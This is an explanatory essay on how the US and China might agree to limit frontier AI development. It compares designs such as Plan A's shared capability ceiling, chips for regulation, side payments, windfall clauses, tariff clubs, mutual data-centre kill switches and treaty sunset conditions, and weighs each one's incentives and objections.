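Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, allows much more development. In the project's *AI 2040* scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, explains the terms. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate nearly all existing ones and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. Companies keep training and selling models up to a capability ceiling, which both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. In the mid-2030s, they hold the ceiling at roughly the level of the most brilliant people while AI systems work on making later systems safe.

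The follower accepts because it is losing the race and would gain from what Astral Codex Ten calls an "enforced tie". The leader accepts because it fears losing control of AI and cannot slow down alone without helping its rival. In the opening example, the leader refuses such a ceiling once it expects more than 3 points from a race, so the plan depends on American leaders becoming much more worried than they now appear.

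An equal ceiling also does not produce equal gains, because a country with more chips can run more copies of the same model. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an American economy growing by 150 per cent a year and a Chinese one growing by 100 per cent. After ten years, the American economy would have grown about nine times as much. To address this, Plan A would confine AI-driven growth to special zones that all parties monitor. The countries would then have to negotiate the size of the zones, which could be as contentious as the number of chips.

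Astral Codex Ten argues that powerful AI would create enough wealth to satisfy everyone. That wealth is a good reason to prefer a deal to a catastrophe, but it would not necessarily lead to a deal sooner. In Fearon's model, a standoff would last just as long if AI made both the gains being divided and the yearly loss from waiting ten times larger.

The best-argued criticism, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan has no procedure for deciding which uses of computing power to allow. In the scenario, a Chinese company discovers in 2031 how to make AI systems learn on the job. American regulators want a ban and Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents bargain and threaten until Xi gives way. The critic doubts that either country would give a rival that much power over its economy without knowing how they would settle such disputes. One of the plan's defenders replies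 that unstructured bargaining with full information would still be better than the present race.

Both may be right, but the missing procedure matters most for dividing gains and costs. Any discovery could make a different country the leader in some technique, and a ban would then hurt that country most. If bargaining power alone settles each case, the parties will reopen the deal whenever power shifts. A third country could break ties, but the critic doubts that Washington or Beijing would accept this.

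The critic also questions whether China would think it needed rescuing. China leads in batteries, robots, electricity and many other industries, and might expect to catch up in AI. The defender answers that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. That is reasonable, but a deal needs both countries to want it at once. They might both want one if they were nearly equal in AI, but near equality would also make a secret breakout quicker.

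The cost of verification should be a smaller obstacle. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, estimates that the initial equipment would cost a few billion dollars and that verification would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. These sums are very small compared with what the largest American companies already spend on data centres.

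### Chips in return for regulation

Another way to win consent is to sell chips only to countries that regulate AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would certify each country's rules for frontier AI, and countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. The agency would also promote research and share benefits, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear power.

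Chip suppliers are well placed to enforce such a bargain. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each product on the main nuclear export list has between six and 59 manufacturers. AI chips also go out of date in a few years, so suppliers can still apply pressure long after the first delivery by withholding replacements. A country that had to replace a quarter of its chips every year would lose a quarter of its capacity in a one-year cut-off.

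The agreement mainly wins the consent of countries that import chips. Suppliers lose revenue because they refuse to sell to outsiders. The agreement puts much less pressure on a country that makes its own chips, and China is trying to become one. Belfield also proposes a joint AI project between the United States and its allies, which leaves agreements with adversaries to its last phase. From Beijing's point of view, this sequence would strengthen the side that is already ahead before offering China anything.

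Importers also need assurance that they will keep receiving chips if they comply. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) describes an American rule from the start of that year that capped chip exports to a middle tier of countries. Companies building data centres there could get special authorisations if they met American standards. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, so a country that had reorganised its industry around those terms would have lost them within months.

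*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points to a similar weakness among suppliers. Several governments can share a list of countries that may not buy chips, but it is hard to stop one of them from later allowing sales to those countries. The temptation would grow as the others complied, because the remaining seller could charge more.

Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) puts more emphasis on what members receive. Its name recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. Members would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out, and prevent outsiders from undercutting the agreement. The countries with chips and advanced models would provide the benefits at their own expense, and could withhold them from any member that broke the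 rules.

The nuclear precedent also shows that a recipient can misuse shared technology. Canada gave India a research reactor for peaceful use, and India used plutonium from it in its first nuclear test in 1974. AI chips are even easier to redirect, because chips that serve customers can be used to train a new model the next day.

The problem is worse when chips go to the follower itself. In the cap example, moving 10 units, a tenth of the leader's chips, to the follower would leave them with 90 and 50. The leader would then have 1.8 times as many chips as the follower, down from 2.5, and its lead would shrink by about a third, from about 4.3 months to 2.8. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) called chips the most important ingredient in AI and argued that the United States and its allies had to stay ahead. A government that offered China chips in exchange for its consent could therefore expect opposition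 from at least one of the firms it was trying to restrain.

Some forms of access carry less risk for the leader. It could rent the follower computing power in its own data centres and cut off access after a violation. It could also supply chips that are good at running finished models but poor at training new ones, though *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that the follower could probably adapt today's versions for training. These safer forms are worth less to the follower because they leave it dependent on a rival.

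### Paying in money, models or future profits

Sharing money speeds up a rival's AI development less directly than sharing technology does. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) divides the options into sharing resources such as chips and data, access to finished AI systems, and financial proceeds. A country could offer any of these on the condition that recipients follow safety rules. The report, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, focuses mainly on low- and middle-income countries, so it is a better guide to winning the consent of the wider world than that of a close rival.

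Each option can fail as a bargaining tool. A country will not make concessions for something it could get on the market anyway, and people in most countries can already use the leading chatbots. More advanced models would be a better inducement, but the recipient could use them for attacks or copy their abilities by distillation. Cash avoids that danger only if the agreement also limits chips, because the recipient could otherwise spend it on more chips. Dennis and colleagues add that powerful countries may use benefit sharing to coerce weaker ones. A country whose hospitals rely on foreign AI may have little choice but to accept new terms from the supplier.

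The timing of a payment affects whether either side keeps its promise. Suppose the leader owes the follower 12 points for a year's compliance, and the follower could gain 3 points by breaking the deal. If the leader pays everything in advance, the follower can take the money and break the deal. If the leader pays 1 point at the end of each month and stops at the first violation, the follower complies until fewer than three payments remain. Holding back 4 points until the end would remove the follower's incentive to break the deal in the final months, but the leader might then refuse to pay. To prevent this, the two sides could deposit the money with a neutral bank and agree in advance whose inspection report would release it.

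Such payments can make a pause last longer in Gan's model, but someone has to fund them. Taxpayers in the leading country might object to paying a rival. The Multilateral Fund spread the cost of the ozone agreement over many rich countries, and an AI fund could do the same, since all of them would benefit from the added safety, though each would still prefer the others to contribute.

O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause in 2020. AI firms would sign a binding promise to give away part of any extraordinary profits, so the money would come from whichever firms gained the most. In their illustrative schedule, a firm would owe nothing on profits below 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent on profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent on profits between 1 and 10 per cent, and 50 per cent on anything above that. If world output is $110 trillion, a firm would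 owe nothing on its first $110 billion of yearly profit, and a firm with $2.2 trillion of profit would owe about $230 billion.

The promise costs firms little today because few expect to earn so much. The winner's shareholders would pay later, and courts would enforce the contract. The clause could reassure the public, and perhaps governments without AI firms, that one company would not keep all the gains. It does less for a follower asked to pause now, since the money would arrive only after someone had won. A firm rich enough to owe $230 billion might also be able to delay a lawsuit for years or move to a friendlier country.

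### Penalties for staying outside

Unlike a side payment, a club works by making refusal more expensive. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed that countries with a minimum carbon price put a small tariff on all imports from countries without that minimum price. He simulated 15 regions and found that no climate club could hold together without a penalty. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of about 2 per cent brought in nearly every region. At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring in every region.

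Members gain from punishing outsiders, which is part of the design's appeal. A modest tariff raises revenue and pushes down the price of imports, so the threat is credible. Refusing to sell chips is less attractive because the seller loses customers. Nordhaus also wanted to change trade law so that outsiders could not lawfully retaliate. Without such a rule, the penalty could start the kind of trade war that left every government worse off in Ossa's model.

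A tariff of the size Nordhaus proposed would probably not persuade a frontier power to join. If a country exports goods worth 10 per cent of its output to club members, a 2 per cent tariff would cost it at most about 0.2 per cent of output, far less than the gains many governments expect from AI. The tariff could be more persuasive to a country that hosts data centres for foreign firms or has a small AI industry of its own. Countries without a frontier developer would join easily, but they would give up little.

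The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have suggested a cartel of states and firms. Members of an ordinary cartel limit production and share the extra profits. Members of an AI cartel could similarly limit the pace of development, so firms would have a financial reason to accept the limit.

Suppose three firms each have $50 billion in revenue and spend $40 billion of it on a new model just to keep their customers. Each makes a profit of $10 billion. If all three agree to skip the new model, each makes $50 billion. But a firm that trained one in secret and took all the customers would make $110 billion, so the firms would still need governments to enforce the agreement. Governments could withdraw a cheating firm's licence or cut off its supply of chips.

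Customers would lose from this arrangement because they would get slower progress for their subscriptions, and so would new firms that the cartel kept out. American antitrust law would forbid it unless Congress approved. The gains would also go mainly to countries whose firms already have large sales. Chinese firms earn so much less than American ones that Beijing would probably demand a larger quota or a share of the profits, and the members could argue over quotas as the coffee exporters did. The waiting period and capability limits that American firms proposed in November 2026 avoid that argument only because they include no quotas.

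### Letting each side switch off the other

Several designs are meant to make promises believable by giving each side control over the other's machines. Finke describes agreements in which the parties hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them can halt development by withholding its key. Plan A includes switches of this kind for data centres built after the deal. According to the Kokotajlo interview, another option is to build the new data centres in third countries, with American centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the other's new computing power without attacking its territory.

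This would be a valuable concession to a follower, and it involves no chips. A follower's main fear in a pause is that the leader will restart later from a stronger position, and a key lets the follower prevent that. The leader gets the same protection against a breakout, so both sides have less reason to strike first or to hoard chips.

The switches would not hurt both sides equally, however. Suppose that losing its AI data centres would cost the leader 20 per cent of its national income and the follower 10 per cent. If using one switch leads the other side to use its own, both would lose their data centres, but the follower would lose a smaller share of its income. It could therefore threaten a shutdown to win concessions on AI or on an unrelated trade dispute. Plan A's critic similarly argues that China might gain by crippling everyone's computing power if China's economy relied less on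 it.

False alarms are another danger, because experts may disagree over whether an AI system has become dangerous, whereas radar can detect a missile launch. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that deliberately vulnerable data centres would invite sabotage or seizure, because each side might fear losing them if it waited. He also objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia merely as convenient locations, when they would be hosting valuable targets for a foreign power, would want payment, and could threaten to seize the equipment themselves.

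Governments could not install reliable switches today. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the international proposals depend on tools that do not yet meet the standard a government would need, including meters on the chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing mechanisms that could resist a capable state would take two to five years, and they hope that fitting them to existing chips would take only another one or two. Until then, inspectors would have to be at the data centres in person.

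### Who decides when the limit ends

A limit on AI may become unnecessary if researchers learn to control more powerful systems, so a treaty needs some way to relax it. None of the eight past agreements Finke examined stated conditions for ending the whole treaty because it had achieved its purpose. He grades several possible conditions for an AI treaty by how well they track the danger and how easily the parties could check them. The last column adds who might exploit each condition.

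| Condition for relaxing the limit | Tracks the danger | Easy to check | Who could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | The side that has prepared most for a restart |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Anyone willing to stage an incident to keep the limit |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | A country whose membership is required |
| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | The side with most influence over the experts |

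Finke recommends a five-year agreement that sets up a new organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties cannot accept its proposals by the end of the term, they may extend the agreement by two years or let it lapse. A country could leave early on four months' notice after extraordinary events, so that it could respond if an outsider began building a large data centre.

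A fixed-term pause is much easier to sign than the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, which has no end date and only a review every three years. But the rule for what happens if talks fail affects everyone's bargaining position. Suppose renewing the pause is worth 9 points a year in total, while letting it lapse starts a race worth 4 points a year to the leader and 1 to the follower. Renewal then adds 4 points, and if the parties split that gain equally, the leader ends up with 6 and the follower with 3. If the leader builds up its stock of AI chips during the first term until a race is worth 6 points to it, renewal adds only 2 points, and the leader ends up with 7 and the follower with 2.

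An agreement with an end date rewards a party that prepares for a race while it is supposed to be holding back. Limits on chips would reduce that reward. The parties could also agree that the old terms continue until they adopt new ones, but then the party that likes the old terms has no reason to settle. No rule fully removes the bargaining advantage, because one side will always do better than the other when talks fail.

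### Settling the shares before anyone has won

The parties could also agree now on how to divide future gains. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, that some agreements will be easier to reach while nobody knows who will come out ahead.

Suppose the winner of the race gets 10 points and promises the loser 3 of them. If each side has an even chance of winning, each can expect 5 points with or without the promise, but the promise protects both from ending up with nothing and makes cutting corners on safety less worthwhile. If the leader has a 70 per cent chance of winning, it expects 7 points without the promise and 5.8 with it, so it would have to value the added safety at more than 1.2 points to agree. Such a promise becomes harder to get the longer one side stays ahead.

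Such a deal would be easier for the American firms, which keep overtaking each other, than for the United States and China. But the two governments could settle matters in which neither has a clear lead yet, such as how to share the income from discoveries that AI makes after a pause.

The winner would have to keep its word after winning, when it has the least reason to. It is more likely to do so if the loser still has some power over it. Fearon argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that AI as capable as people would not free nuclear powers from their vulnerability to each other. If he is right, neither the United States nor China could safely treat the other as powerless. But a nuclear threat is poorly suited to enforcing a promise to share profits, and it doesn't protect firms or countries without nuclear weapons. Regular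 payments, a supply of chips or keys to each other's data centres would give the loser leverage it could more easily use.

| Design | Obstacle it addresses | Whose consent it buys, and who pays | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training threshold with two vetoes (Scher and colleagues) | Fear of cheating | The United States and China, with vetoes; the leader gives up future growth | Other countries may resent it, and either power can block a restart |
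| A ceiling that rises for both (Plan A) | The follower's refusal to stay behind | The follower; the leader pays with its lead | Later decisions depend on bargaining power |
| Chips for regulation (Belfield, O'Keefe) | Countries that would stay outside | Chip importers; suppliers pay in lost sales or shared technology | Chips can speed up a rival, and suppliers can change the terms |
| Money in instalments | Unequal gains | Whichever side the limit favours less; the other side or a common fund pays | The recipient may buy chips, and the payer may stop |
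| Windfall clause | Fear that one firm will keep everything | The public and countries without AI firms; the winner's shareholders pay | The money comes too late to pay for a pause |
| Tariff club (Nordhaus) | Free riding | Smaller trading countries; outsiders pay | Too weak to move a frontier power, and outsiders may retaliate |
| Cartel of states and firms (Vaynman and Volpe) | Firms' lost profits | Leading firms; customers and new firms pay | It breaks antitrust law unless Congress approves, and members will dispute quotas |
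| Keys to each other's data centres | Promises that a stronger party could break later | A follower that fears a restart; both sides accept the risk of a shutdown | False alarms and blackmail |
| Short term with a review (Finke) | Uncertainty about who will gain | Governments that fear a permanent commitment; the side with the weaker position at renewal pays | Parties prepare to race before the end date |
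| Shares settled in advance (MacAskill and Moorhouse) | A dispute over who gets the better deal | Competitors with similar chances; the eventual winner pays | The winner may reopen the deal |
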